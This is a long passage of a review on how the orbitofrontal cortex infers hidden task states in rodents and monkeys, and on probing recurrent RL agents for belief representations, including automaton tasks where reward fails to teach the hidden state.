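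Value signals differ between species as well. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found groups of value neurons in mice that match those in monkeys, except that the mouse neurons were tied to an offer's location rather than the type of juice. Anatomy may explain some of this. Rao, Six and colleagues (2025), in *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making*, explain that rodents have no clear counterpart to much of the human OFC, and that even humans and monkeys have value signals in different parts of the region. They think a theory that reconciles task states with state-dependent values still needs to be developed.

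### What a recording leaves open

A variable that can be decoded from a brain or an artificial network may go unused or serve an unexpected purpose. Researchers long assumed that value signals in the OFC were an input to choice, but Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) argue from work in rats that these signals "drive learning, not choice". Correlations with errors, such as those in the face-and-house task and the odor task, make it more plausible that the subject relies on the decoded information. They cannot establish this, because a failure elsewhere in the brain could both cause the error and disturb the OFC.

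A decoded variable may also stand in for another that varies with it. In the odor task, the obvious alternative to the hidden state is the discounted return. At odor M the current trial never pays, but the rewards that follow arrive in a different order. Up to the end of the sequence, with a discount factor of 0.9, the return is

$$\text{2a: } 0.9 + 0.9^3 \approx 1.63 \qquad\qquad \text{2b: } 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 \approx 1.54$$

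A region that carried only this return would distinguish the two sequences at M without representing either of them. Removing the signal for the *current* reward, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2019, does not remove this difference in return. The rats were apparently sensitive to the difference, because they started the trial with M at different speeds in 2a and 2b. The opening odors of 1a and 1b show that the OFC carries more than return, since the two sequences have identical rewards throughout. However, those odors are observable rather than hidden. The face-and-house task is less open to this objection because the reward was the same in every state.

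The information may also originate elsewhere. Schuck and colleagues do not claim that only the OFC represents task states. They could decode all three hidden facts only in the medial OFC, but they used a lenient statistical threshold, and MRI loses less signal in the medial OFC than in the lateral OFC. In visual areas specialized for faces and places, better decoding was also associated with fewer errors ($r = -0.40$).

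A failure to decode can also mislead, because a decoder that only counts spikes can miss information in their timing. During the cue in the monkey experiment, the OFC neurons that would later encode the state did not yet fire more in one state than in the other. But their spikes were already more tightly timed to a slow rhythm, shared with the hippocampus, when the cue was for their preferred state.

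## What changes when the orbitofrontal cortex is damaged or silenced

If the OFC supplies hidden task states to the rest of the brain, damage to it should disturb whatever uses them. Behavior may not reveal the disturbance, because an animal that loses one strategy can often get its reward with another. One research group examined dopamine neurons instead. These neurons signal prediction errors, which depend on what the brain expected, so a change in their responses after OFC damage is a clue to what the OFC had contributed to the expectation.

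### Prediction errors after OFC damage

Rats smelled one of three odors at a port and then went to one of two wells for a sweet drink. One odor meant that only the left well would give a drink, another that only the right well would, and the third that both would. The size and timing of the drinks changed every 60 trials, without warning.

| Block | First well | Second well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one drop, short delay | one drop, long delay |
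| 2 | one drop, long delay | one drop, short delay |
| 3 | two drops | one drop |
| 4 | one drop | two drops |

The group destroyed OFC neurons in one hemisphere only and recorded dopamine neurons on the same side. The other hemisphere kept the rats' behavior normal, so altered behavior cannot explain the altered dopamine responses. As Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, the response to an omitted reward largely disappeared, while the response to an unexpected reward was smaller and faded more slowly with learning.

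The group first hypothesized that the OFC provides the expected value that dopamine neurons compare with the actual reward. Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, argue that a loss of hidden states fits the data better. On their account, the damaged side of the brain can still learn values but can no longer represent which well the rat is at. Both wells feel much the same to a rat with its nose inside, and only the memory of the odor and the last movement distinguishes them. Without that memory, both wells are assigned the same value, the average of their rewards.

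A simplified calculation that includes only the second drop, gives it a value of 1, and assumes the rat visits both wells equally often shows how the predictions differ. The prediction error is the value received minus the value expected. Each table cell shows the error at the start of the block, followed by an arrow and the error at the end.

| | Second drop arrives, block 3 | Second drop arrives, block 4 | Second drop missing, block 4 |
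|---|---|---|---|
| Intact brain | +1 → 0 | +1 → 0 | −1 → 0 |
| No value signal | +1 → +1 | +1 → +1 | 0 → 0 |
| Wells merged into one state | +1 → +0.5 | +0.5 → +0.5 | −0.5 → −0.5 |

A brain with no value signal never expects the drop, so every drop is a complete surprise. A brain that treats the two wells as one learns in block 3 that a second drop comes half the time. When the wells swap rewards in block 4, the second drop still comes half the time on average, so the brain has nothing new to learn.

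Wilson and colleagues found the pattern in the bottom row at two of the three block changes. When the short and long delays swapped between blocks 1 and 2, the average over both wells stayed the same, and dopamine neurons on the damaged side responded no more strongly to the early reward at the start of the block than at the end. When the average rose in block 3, their response to each drop of reward began high and then fell, which could not have happened in a brain without values. The neurons also still responded differently to odors that predicted better and worse rewards.

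The third block change fits less well. Merged wells should produce no change at the start of block 4, but the neurons responded more strongly there. Wilson and colleagues explain that the experimenters had sometimes added a third drop in that block to keep a rat interested, which raised the average. They saw responses to this extra drop in 13 of 14 example recordings, and adding it to their model removed the mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but they found it after seeing the result. The missing response to omitted reward is not decisive either, because a brain without a value signal would also show none. The case for lost states depends mainly on the contrast between the first two block changes.

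### Older lesions and the hippocampus

Wilson and colleagues used the same idea to explain older experiments. In one, monkeys had to alternate between two options, with a 5-second delay between trials. Intact monkeys reached about 90% correct. Monkeys with OFC damage were still at chance after 2,000 trials, yet such monkeys could learn to alternate without the delay. A loss of remembered states, but not a loss of values, would explain why the delay mattered. Without a record of the last choice, every trial looks the same, and an animal can't learn opposite preferences for a single state.

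Reversal learning, in which the rewarded option changes, has a similar explanation. An animal with separate states for "left is rewarded" and "right is rewarded" can switch between them and keep what it learned in each, while an animal with only one state must unlearn its old preference at every reversal. As this account predicts, OFC damage in the classic monkey experiment slowed reversals but not initial learning. But Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, cite a later finding that monkeys were impaired at reversals when surgeons removed the OFC by suction, which also cuts nerve fibers passing through it, but not when a toxin killed only the cells. Some of the older deficits may therefore come from disconnecting other regions.

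The dopamine experiment does not have this problem because the group used a toxin. Zhang and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with damage to the hippocampus. In control rats, 13 of 44 reward-responsive dopamine neurons changed their firing significantly as an unexpected reward became familiar, and 7 did so for an omitted reward. In rats with hippocampal damage, only 5 of 66 and 2 of 66 did. Their responses to the odors were almost normal, however, and changed with the new rewards after each block change.

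Merging the two wells could not explain this combination, because it removes the errors at the time of reward, and without them nothing updates the value of the odors. The merged model also responded strongly the first time a second drop arrived in block 3, which the rats did not. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their model a separate set of states for each block, reasoning that the rats had met all four blocks many times. They simulated hippocampal damage as uncertainty about which block the rat is in. An unexpected second drop then quickly shifts the model's belief toward a two-drop block. A second drop is normal in that block, so it produces little prediction error, and the new belief also brings the right values for the odors on the next trial. This model fitted the recordings far better than the first.

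Zhang and colleagues conclude that the OFC tracks states within a trial, such as which well the rat is at, while the hippocampus tracks the current block. Both regions also carry information unrelated to the amount of reward. According to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (2024), dopamine neurons normally fire more when a drink changes flavor but not value, and damage to either region abolished this response.

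### One reward or ten

Prediction errors on one side of the brain show what information reaches the dopamine neurons, but not whether the animal needs that information. Vertechi and colleagues tested whether it does, using a foraging task for mice. Only one of two ports could give water at any moment. Each poke at the active port gave water with probability 0.9 and made the other port active with probability 0.3. Moving to the other port took time, so after each unrewarded poke the mouse had to decide whether to try again or leave.

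A mouse that infers the hidden state should ignore how many rewards it has had. A reward proves that the port was active a moment ago, so the chance that it is still active is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. This is equally true after one reward and after ten. If the next poke fails, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1} \times 0.7 \approx 0.13$$

The fraction is the probability that the port was active when the poke failed, and the final 0.7 allows for a switch since then.

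The alternative is a *stimulus-bound* strategy, which adds up rewards and failures without any hidden state. Suppose the value of a port moves 30% of the way toward 1 after a reward and 30% of the way toward 0 after a failure, and the mouse leaves when the value drops below 0.2. After a single reward, the mouse leaves after two failures, but after ten rewards, it leaves after five.

Mice new to the task behaved like this, tolerating more failures after more rewards, but the relationship disappeared over 12 days of training. A second test, with rewards on only 30% of pokes, also suggested that the mice were inferring. Failures before a reward should make a mouse give up sooner after it if the mouse simply adds up values, but should have no effect if the mouse infers, because the reward makes them irrelevant. Earlier failures did not make the mice leave sooner, and if anything the mice stayed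 slightly longer.

Vertechi and colleagues then used light to silence either the OFC or the neighboring anterior cingulate cortex in trained mice. Silencing the cingulate cortex made the mice leave later, but they still showed the signs of inference. Silencing the OFC moved them back toward the stimulus-bound strategy. This makes it less likely that the loss of inference is a general effect of silencing frontal cortex, although the comparison covers only two regions.

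### Rich and poor blocks

Christine Constantinople's laboratory at New York University silenced the orbitofrontal cortex and recorded from it in a task where the hidden state lasted for many trials. *Neural dynamics in the orbitofrontal cortex reveal cognitive strategies* (Schiereck, Pérez-Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The paper was published in *Neuron* in 2025 as *The orbitofrontal cortex updates beliefs for state inference*. The laboratory trained 349 rats. On each trial a tone indicated how much water was on offer: 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 microliters. The water came after an unpredictable delay, and on 15% to 25% of trials it never came. The rat could give up at any time and start a new trial. How long it waited before giving up shows how much it valued the offer.

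The hidden state was the current block, which lasted 40 completed trials. Low blocks offered only the three smallest amounts and high blocks only the three largest. Mixed blocks came in between and offered all five. An offer of 20 microliters was the best in a low block and the worst in a high one. Well-trained rats waited about 10% less for it in high blocks, where waiting meant missing better offers.

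That difference alone does not demonstrate inference. Schiereck and colleagues compared two explanations. In the first, the rat uses Bayes' rule to work out which block is most likely and waits for

$$WT = D\,\tau \log\left(\frac{C}{1-C} \cdot \frac{R - \kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the offer, $C$ the probability that the water will come at all, $\tau$ the average delay and $D$ a scaling constant. The remaining term, $\kappa$, is the cost of waiting instead of moving on. It has one fixed value for each type of block, and a higher $\kappa$ means a shorter wait. The second explanation is *divisive normalization*, in which the rat divides each offer by a running sum of recent offers:

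$$WT_t = \frac{K R_t}{1 + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{60} R_{t-k}}$$

where $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A rat that does this also waits less in rich blocks, because the sum is larger there, but it has no notion of a block.

The two explanations make different predictions on certain trials. If a low block has just ended and the rat hears the tone for 80 microliters, Bayes' rule immediately reduces the probability of a low block to zero, because low blocks never offer that much. Under divisive normalization, the same offer is only one of 60 numbers in a sum. Schiereck and colleagues call such trials *incongruent*. They occur only at the start of mixed blocks. When a low block begins, every offer the rat hears could also have come from a mixed block. Each offer favors "low" over "mixed" by a ratio of only 1/3 to 1/5, so even an ideal observer needs several trials to detect the change.

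After the first incongruent trial, well-trained rats waited equally long for a given offer whether the previous block had been low or high. In the same rats' first 15 sessions with the blocks, waiting times depended on the previous block and kept drifting. Divisive normalization also predicted which of these early sessions would show the larger difference between blocks, but it did not do so for the trained rats. The rats seem to have first adapted to recent rewards and later learned to infer the block.

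The laboratory recorded 10,605 neurons from 42 rats, some trained and some new to the blocks. A statistical model that was given no information about the task separated each session's neural activity into fast components that varied within a trial and one slow component that changed from trial to trial. The slow component carried information about the block in both groups of rats, so a researcher who had only decoded the block might have concluded that both groups were inferring it.

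In trained rats, the slow component had one level after low blocks and another after high blocks, and it jumped to a common level after a single incongruent trial. In untrained rats, it followed the size of the previous offer and did not jump. Belief updating was visible only in the rats that used inference because the untrained rats had no belief for an incongruent trial to change, although their neural activity reflected recent rewards, which vary with the block. Among individual neurons, three groups responded to the incongruent trial in trained rats, and none did in untrained rats.

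Schiereck and colleagues could decode the block about equally well from motor, visual and smell-related cortex. Of these areas, only motor cortex responded differently to incongruent trials, perhaps because the rats move differently once their belief changes.

To test whether the rats needed this activity, the laboratory injected muscimol, which suppresses neural firing, into the lateral OFC on both sides of the brain in nine trained rats. With the drug, the rats' waiting times for 20 microliters differed less between high and low blocks. Without the drug, the rats had adjusted to a new block by trials 15 to 20. With it, they had not adjusted by then but had by trials 35 to 40. In these data, the ability to infer became slower and weaker, although Neuroscience News' *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed* reported that it vanished.

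The silenced rats' waiting times in mixed blocks remained insensitive to previous offers, so the rats had not returned to the beginner's strategy. The mice of Vertechi and colleagues, by contrast, did fall back on adding up rewards. Schiereck and colleagues could reproduce the effect in rats with "sticky" beliefs. In their inference model, the belief at the end of one trial becomes the starting point for the next. They added a chance that this step fails, in which case the rat starts the next trial with the same belief it had at the start of the previous one. If the step fails half the time, half of the evidence is lost and the rat takes roughly twice as long to notice a new block.

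*Orbitofrontal cortex is required to infer hidden task states* (Schiereck, 2022), an earlier analysis from the same project, explained the deficit slightly differently, as poorer use of knowledge about how long blocks last and which blocks follow which. In the 2024 paper, degrading this knowledge in the model did not reproduce every effect. Both analyses support a role for the region in inference, but the exact computation is less certain because the conclusion depends on which impairments the researchers test in the model. The 2022 abstract also reports that silencing left the rats' sensitivity to the offered *amount* intact. If the region computed the value of every offer, silencing it should have affected that sensitivity too.

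The laboratory did not silence the OFC in untrained rats, so divisive normalization may need the OFC as well. In this experiment, rats without a working OFC were slow to recognize a new block, which complicates the division of labor proposed by Zhang and colleagues, in which the hippocampus rather than the OFC keeps track of blocks. Zhang and colleagues allow for overlap between the regions, however, and Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, found that mice choosing between two options also need part of the hippocampus for this kind of inference.

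### Learning without choosing

If silencing the OFC spares the valuation of offers, the value signals in so many of its neurons may have another function. Miller and colleagues tested whether these signals support learning, using a task that separates learning from choosing. A rat first made a choice, which led with some probability to one of two second stages, where it found out whether it had earned a reward. The researchers used light to silence the OFC for part of a trial. Silencing it during the choice had no effect on behavior, but silencing it during the second stage impaired the rats' learning from the outcome.

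OFC neurons in this task carried several signals at once, so Miller and colleagues used a model of the rats' strategy to test which signal's loss would produce the observed changes in behavior. The changes matched a loss of the outcome's expected value, not of the reward itself, even though the reward signal was stronger. They propose that this value goes to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, which then changes how the animal chooses. In an artificial agent, a critic provides this kind of value signal.

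Experiments on flavor preferences gave similar results. *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) found that rats could make familiar choices between flavors without the OFC but needed its lateral part to form or revise the preferences behind those choices. Miller and colleagues cite a related result. Rats that had eaten their fill of one flavor before a session normally chose it less often, but silencing the OFC impaired this adjustment.

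These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the rat OFC compares options at the moment of choice. They fit more easily with the idea that it represents hidden states, because an animal can learn from an outcome either by changing a stored value or by keeping its values and changing its belief about the situation. Silencing the OFC at the time of the outcome could interfere with either process. Miller and colleagues favor the first interpretation, but the mice of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, in a task with a similar structure, relied on changing their beliefs, and manipulating dopamine at the outcome did not alter their next choices.

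Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a neural network to show one way the mouse could acquire a belief that dopamine does not update. A recurrent network, representing the frontal cortex, learned to predict the next observation. This was enough to make it track the hidden state, because where the next reward will appear depends on that state. A second component, representing the basal ganglia, used reinforcement learning to find the value of each situation and the best action. The combined model reproduced the mice's choices, and activity in its cortical part tracked the changing reward probabilities. The model shows that a system can learn the hidden state through prediction and use reward to learn values and actions, but it does not identify the cortical network with the OFC in particular.

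The model also explains why dopamine can reflect beliefs without controlling them. It uses the belief to estimate value, then uses that estimate to compute the prediction error. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) reports that, in mice choosing between two options, models with Bayesian beliefs matched dopamine release better than standard reinforcement learning models did. In Wilson and colleagues' account of rats with orbitofrontal damage, losing the state representation likewise changes the prediction errors.

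### After cocaine

To infer hidden states, an animal must also recognize when two situations that look different are really the same. Zong, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Prior cocaine use disrupts identification of hidden states* that animals without a working OFC can rely too heavily on superficial features and fail to carry over what they have learned. Animals that have taken cocaine or amphetamine show similar problems in several of the same tests, such as reversal learning.

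Zong and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) in rats with a history of cocaine use. Both single neurons and groups of neurons encoded hidden states less accurately. Le and Keiflin (2026), in *Cocaine disrupts hidden states in the brain*, describe the result as a disruption of how the OFC encodes abstract states. The finding connects a known behavioral problem to a specific change in neural coding, and may help explain why people relapse even after treatment. But cocaine affects much more of the brain than the OFC, including regions that send it information, so damage elsewhere could explain the worse coding. The change in coding also may not have caused the change in behavior.

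### What is left of the two accounts

Experiments in rodents count against the strong form of the value account, in which choices depend on comparing values inside the OFC. Silencing the region at the moment of choice does not change the choice, and established preferences persist without it. A weaker form, in which the OFC carries expected values that are used in learning, fits the results better. The juice experiments with monkeys do not contradict this, since they showed only which values the neurons carried, not how the brain used them.

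Supporters of the task-state account do not all mean the same thing by it. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a philosophical study of OFC research, describes how the account arose in the early 2010s as an alternative to earlier theories. It illustrates a task map with a pedestrian waiting to cross a street. In the starting state, the pedestrian is on the south sidewalk. Crossing leads to the north sidewalk with probability 0.6 and to the hospital with probability 0.4, while waiting leads back to the starting state. The OFC might represent the states themselves or the probabilities of moving between them.

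Lesion studies have not settled whether the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) represents task states or the probabilities of moving between them. An animal that lost the states would not know which situation it was in, whereas one that lost only the probabilities would know but could not predict what came next. In the experiment with two wells, both losses would look the same. Wilson and colleagues modeled OFC damage by merging the wells into one state, while Zhang and colleagues kept the wells separate and blurred the probabilities of reaching each from the odors. Both models reproduced the effect of the damage. Schiereck and colleagues propose a third version, in which the OFC updates beliefs. The three versions overlap, but an account that can switch between them is harder to refute than any one of them.

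Evidence from monkeys also counts against the idea that the OFC is needed only for hidden states. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* (2024), monkeys chose between images worth one to five drops of juice, and the values reversed during each session. When the images were new each day, the monkeys had to learn the values by experience, but with a familiar set they could infer the new values from the reversal. Silencing the OFC impaired both kinds of updating. Silencing only its connection to the caudate nucleus impaired updating by experience, and silencing only its connection to the thalamus impaired updating by inference. Consistent with a broader role for the OFC, *Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty* (2025) reports that inhibiting it made rats less likely to repeat a rewarded choice at every level of uncertainty tested,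 including the lowest.

### Needed is not the same as computed here

A region can be necessary for inference without performing it. Elston and Wallis proposed that the monkey hippocampus identifies the state and passes it to the OFC. If so, silencing either region would impair choices that depend on the state, and an experimenter who silenced only the OFC could wrongly conclude that the OFC identifies the state. The monkey pathway experiment narrows down where the OFC sends its output but doesn't show where the OFC gets its information.

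The deficit can also have more than one explanation. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* (2026), mice had to judge whether a run of beeps meant that the task state had changed. Without the OFC, they did best when the beeps were unambiguous and made many more lapses as ambiguity increased. This looks like a failure of inference, but another possibility raised in the paper is that the mice lost track of the current block and so responded less consistently.

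The absence of a deficit is also inconclusive. The rats with OFC damage on one side behaved normally because the other side could take over, and after a permanent lesion the remaining regions have weeks to compensate. Silencing OFC with a drug or light leaves less time for compensation, but like a lesion, it cannot separate the effects of losing value, state and expected-flavor signals. A direct test of the task-state account would change only one of these signals. In the water-offer task, for example, an experimenter could push OFC activity toward its low-block pattern during a high block. If the rat uses that pattern as its belief about the current block, it should wait longer for 20 microliters than it normally does in a high block.

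## Decoding hidden task states from trained agents

A researcher can record every unit of an artificial network at every step and, if the task is small enough, calculate the exact belief that an ideal observer would hold. Lambrechts and colleagues compared network activations with these beliefs in an early systematic test of whether recurrent networks learn to compute them. They trained recurrent versions of the deep Q-network, whose only outputs are value estimates, and made the comparison at many points during training. The networks learned from reward alone, without being trained to match the belief.

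In the simplest task, the agent walks along a corridor to a T-junction and turns up or down. Its first observation shows which way the treasure is, and it has to remember this until it reaches the junction. Other tasks leave the agent uncertain. In one version of the maze, 30% of moves go in a random direction. In another task, a hiker heading for a mountain top gets only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder variant, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

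To compare activations $h$ with the belief $b$, Lambrechts and colleagues estimated their *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

The mutual information between the activations and the belief is zero if the two are independent and positive if they are related in any way, including ways a linear probe would miss. In a corridor of length 50 without random moves, the agent can be in 102 states (51 positions and two treasure locations), so the activations could carry at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Only one bit concerns the treasure and the rest concern the agent's position, so a high total does not by itself show that a network remembers where the treasure is. The high return shows that it does remember, because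 an agent that had forgotten would turn the wrong way half the time.

Networks whose activations carried more information about the belief also achieved higher returns, with a correlation of 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other tasks. These figures pool networks at different stages of training, so anything that improves with training would correlate somewhat with return. Comparing types of recurrent network is more informative. The type that performed worst in the mazes also carried the least information about the belief, but this doesn't show that the information caused the higher returns.

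Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the activations carried more information about the belief over the relevant variables and less about the belief over the drifting ones. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. A network that simply stored everything it observed would not show these trends. But with four irrelevant variables, the activations still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

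### A value estimate does not require a belief

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked the same question about tasks that neuroscientists had given to mice. An odor announced a drink, which arrived 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one task the drink always came, and in the other it failed to come on 10% of trials. The hidden state in the second task is whether a drink is still on its way. By the time half of the drinks would normally have arrived, the chance that none is coming has risen from 0.1 to

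$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.18$$

and by the end of the window it is 1. Dopamine neurons in the mice reflected the difference between the tasks. When the drink always came, the response to it shrank with the delay, as one would expect if a drink that must come soon is less of a surprise. When it sometimes failed to come, the response grew with the delay.

Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 50 units to estimate value from the odors and drinks. The networks made no choices. Their prediction errors reproduced the dopamine pattern and were almost identical to those of a model that computed exact beliefs. The exact belief in these tasks has 25 components, because the state includes the time since the last event. A linear readout of the trained networks explained 61% of the variance in beliefs in the first task and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% before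 training.

Networks with only two units could also learn accurate values, but their activity looked much less like a belief. This is possible because, when actions don't affect events, value is a weighted sum of the beliefs, $V = \sum_i b_i V_i$. A network can learn to produce this one number without keeping the 25 numbers that go into it, so an accurate value estimate does not prove that a network represents a belief.

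A successful probe does not prove that a network learned to represent beliefs. Hennig and colleagues also tested networks in which the recurrent weights stayed random and only the final readout was trained. With suitable starting weights, these networks estimated value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear readout could recover the beliefs from them. Each input to such a network sets off a long, complicated response, so the activity at any moment contains traces of recent inputs. A fitted readout can combine those traces to estimate almost any quantity that depends on them, including a belief.

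The trained networks differed from the random ones in the timing of their activity. In the second task, the belief returns to its resting state about 15 time steps after an odor if no drink comes. The best random networks took around 200 steps to settle, and they took as long after a drink as after an odor. Every trained network took longer to settle after an odor than after a drink, as the belief does.

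### Controls for a probe

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* and added a second test. They first fitted a small network to map an agent's activations to the exact belief. This worked well even for the recurrent layer of an untrained agent, because that layer keeps a jumbled record of the whole history, from which a flexible enough mapping can compute the belief.

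They therefore also fitted the reverse mapping, from the belief to the activations. If a network stores only the belief, two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same activations. If it also stores a record of the history, the activations differ, and no mapping from the belief can predict the difference. Across a range of tasks, the recurrent layers of trained agents encoded the belief along with much other information, so they failed this reverse test even where the agents' choices were close to optimal.

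Two other checks guard against simpler mistakes. The first is to compare the probe's accuracy with the *majority baseline*, the score for always guessing the most common state. If an agent spends 75% of its time in one state, a probe that is right 75% of the time may have found nothing. The second is to test the probe on episodes it was not fitted to. Consecutive steps of an episode have similar activations and often the same hidden state, so a probe fitted to step 10 can get step 11 right by relying on features specific to that episode.

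In a *control task*, the researcher replaces the true labels with arbitrary ones and fits the probe again. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well, its success with the true labels reflects its own flexibility more than the contents of the network. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*.

A probe may also pick up an agent's action rather than the state if the agent always responds to that state with the same action. Testing the frozen network on random play breaks the link between state and action. Lambrechts and colleagues did this and found that training still increased the information about the belief, although the total fell as the actions became more random.

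### Steering a hidden automaton

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, applied such controls to a family of tasks whose hidden state is known exactly. Each task is a *finite automaton*, a fixed set of states with a table, $\delta$, that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. In the *parity* task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it controls the current step, and how much time is left, but never the state. It is rewarded only at the end, and on parity the reward is 1 if the count is even and 0 if it is odd.

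The table makes it possible to calculate the best achievable result. Let $V(q,r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left if the agent plays perfectly, and let $c$ be the probability that it controls a step. With no steps left, $V(q,0)$ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. For earlier steps,

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\underset{a}{\text{mean}}\; V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1)$$

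In the parity task with one step left, an agent that controls the last symbol can always make the count even, while a random symbol makes it even half the time. Each case is equally likely, so the best possible chance of success is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. This chance is the same whether the count is currently even or odd, so it stays at 0.75 however many steps remain. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best possible rate, so a *normalized reward* of 1 is perfect, and random play on parity scores $0.5/0.75 \approx 0.67$.

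Three further measurements examine the network's internals. The *capacity check* trains the same kind of network directly on the correct states. The recurrent network used in most of the experiments then identified the state with 100% accuracy, even in sequences four times longer than any in training. So if an agent with this network does not represent the state, the cause is its training, not a lack of capacity.

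The second measurement is a linear probe, which predicts the state from the features the policy uses to choose actions. Its *probe gap* is its accuracy minus the majority baseline. The third is an activation edit, which shifts those features along the probe's direction. If the policy uses the state, this edit should change its preferred action to the correct one for the new state under $\delta$ more often than a random shift of the same size does.

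The probe gap, which is the probe's accuracy minus the majority baseline, is limited by how often the agent is in its most common state. An agent that made the count even whenever it had control would be in the even state about 75% of the time, because the random symbols also leave the count even half the time. A perfect probe could then beat the baseline by only 0.25. An agent also trained to predict the true state is a fair comparison, and on parity it reached a gap of 0.28.

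The table compares parity with a second task, which treats the symbols as the digits of a binary number and gives a reward if the final number is divisible by 3. The hidden state in this second task is the remainder after division by 3.

| Training | Parity: normalized reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: normalized reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
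| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, five times as long | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO plus training to predict the state | – | 0.28 | – | 0.36 |

A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, learned neither task with the standard amount of training. On division by 3, longer training raised both the reward and the probe gap almost to their limits, so a single reward at the end of each episode was enough for the agent to learn the hidden state. Longer training did not help on parity. PPO made some progress on parity, though its results varied widely between runs.

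Larger divisors were harder. With a divisor of 3, PPO agents reached 99% of the probe gap of agents trained on the true state. With a divisor of 11, they reached 31% and had a normalized reward of 0.46.

### Which states reward fails to teach

Parity and the division tasks with odd divisors are *permutation automata*, which means that no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. A task that gives a reward if the last symbol is 0 has two states, like parity, but a 0 leads to the same state from either of them, so the symbols before it stop mattering. On parity, the agent has to keep a running count because earlier symbols always matter.

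Allchin tested whether this property predicts failure on 153 newly generated automata with three to seven states. An automaton counted as a failure if the probe recovered, on average, less than half of the possible margin above the majority baseline. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, as did 20 of the 50 others. The property is a useful warning that can be checked before training, but its absence does not guarantee success.

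Nearly all the failures persisted under the controls. A nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of the 106. When Allchin tested the frozen networks on random play, 102 remained failures and ten more automata failed. These ten had looked better because the agents' own behavior kept them in a narrower mix of states.

The failure rate is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata. The permutation automata that give the agent the least control make up only about 1% of random automata that pass the study's basic tests. Allchin also extracted seven automata from records of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned them all. However, the checksum rule for product barcodes is a permutation automaton, and agents trained on it fell 0.82 short of a perfect normalized reward,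 with a probe gap of just 0.03.

Agents rarely performed well without representing the state. Of the 106 agents that failed to represent it, only 2 had a normalized reward of 0.85 or more, and the median was 0.48, so most were visibly bad at the task. High-reward failures are the most worrying kind because the reward gives no hint of the problem.

The opposite occurred on a task that gives a reward if the sequence ends in 1000, where the state was decodable (probe gap 0.62) but the agents controlled it poorly (normalized reward 0.41). On a similar task with the ending 101, Allchin edited activations to test whether the policies used the state. Across five training runs, the edit produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random shifts. In two of the five policies, it did no better than the random shifts. In seven policies that had also trained to predict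 the state, the edit worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random shifts. Agents with the same design and task therefore differed in whether they used a decodable state.

In a preliminary version of the experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5, a probe could still identify a remainder in one agent with 78% accuracy after the agent's reward had collapsed below the level of random play. Chance would be about 14%. But the same probe scored 87% on the model before any reinforcement learning, so the agent had started with the state and lost a little of it, rather than learning it from reward.

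### Why an early action goes uncredited

The proposed explanation for why permutation automata are difficult is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose the agent chooses a 1 early in a parity episode. If any later symbol is random, the final count is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent chose. The early choice still affects the hidden state, because the count includes it, but not the chance of reward, so the reward contains no information about whether the choice was good.

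Other permutation automata hide early actions more gradually. Let $\sigma$ be the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states in their chance of success. If $s$ steps follow an action, Allchin shows that the expected learning signal for it is at most a constant times

$$\left(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\right)^s$$

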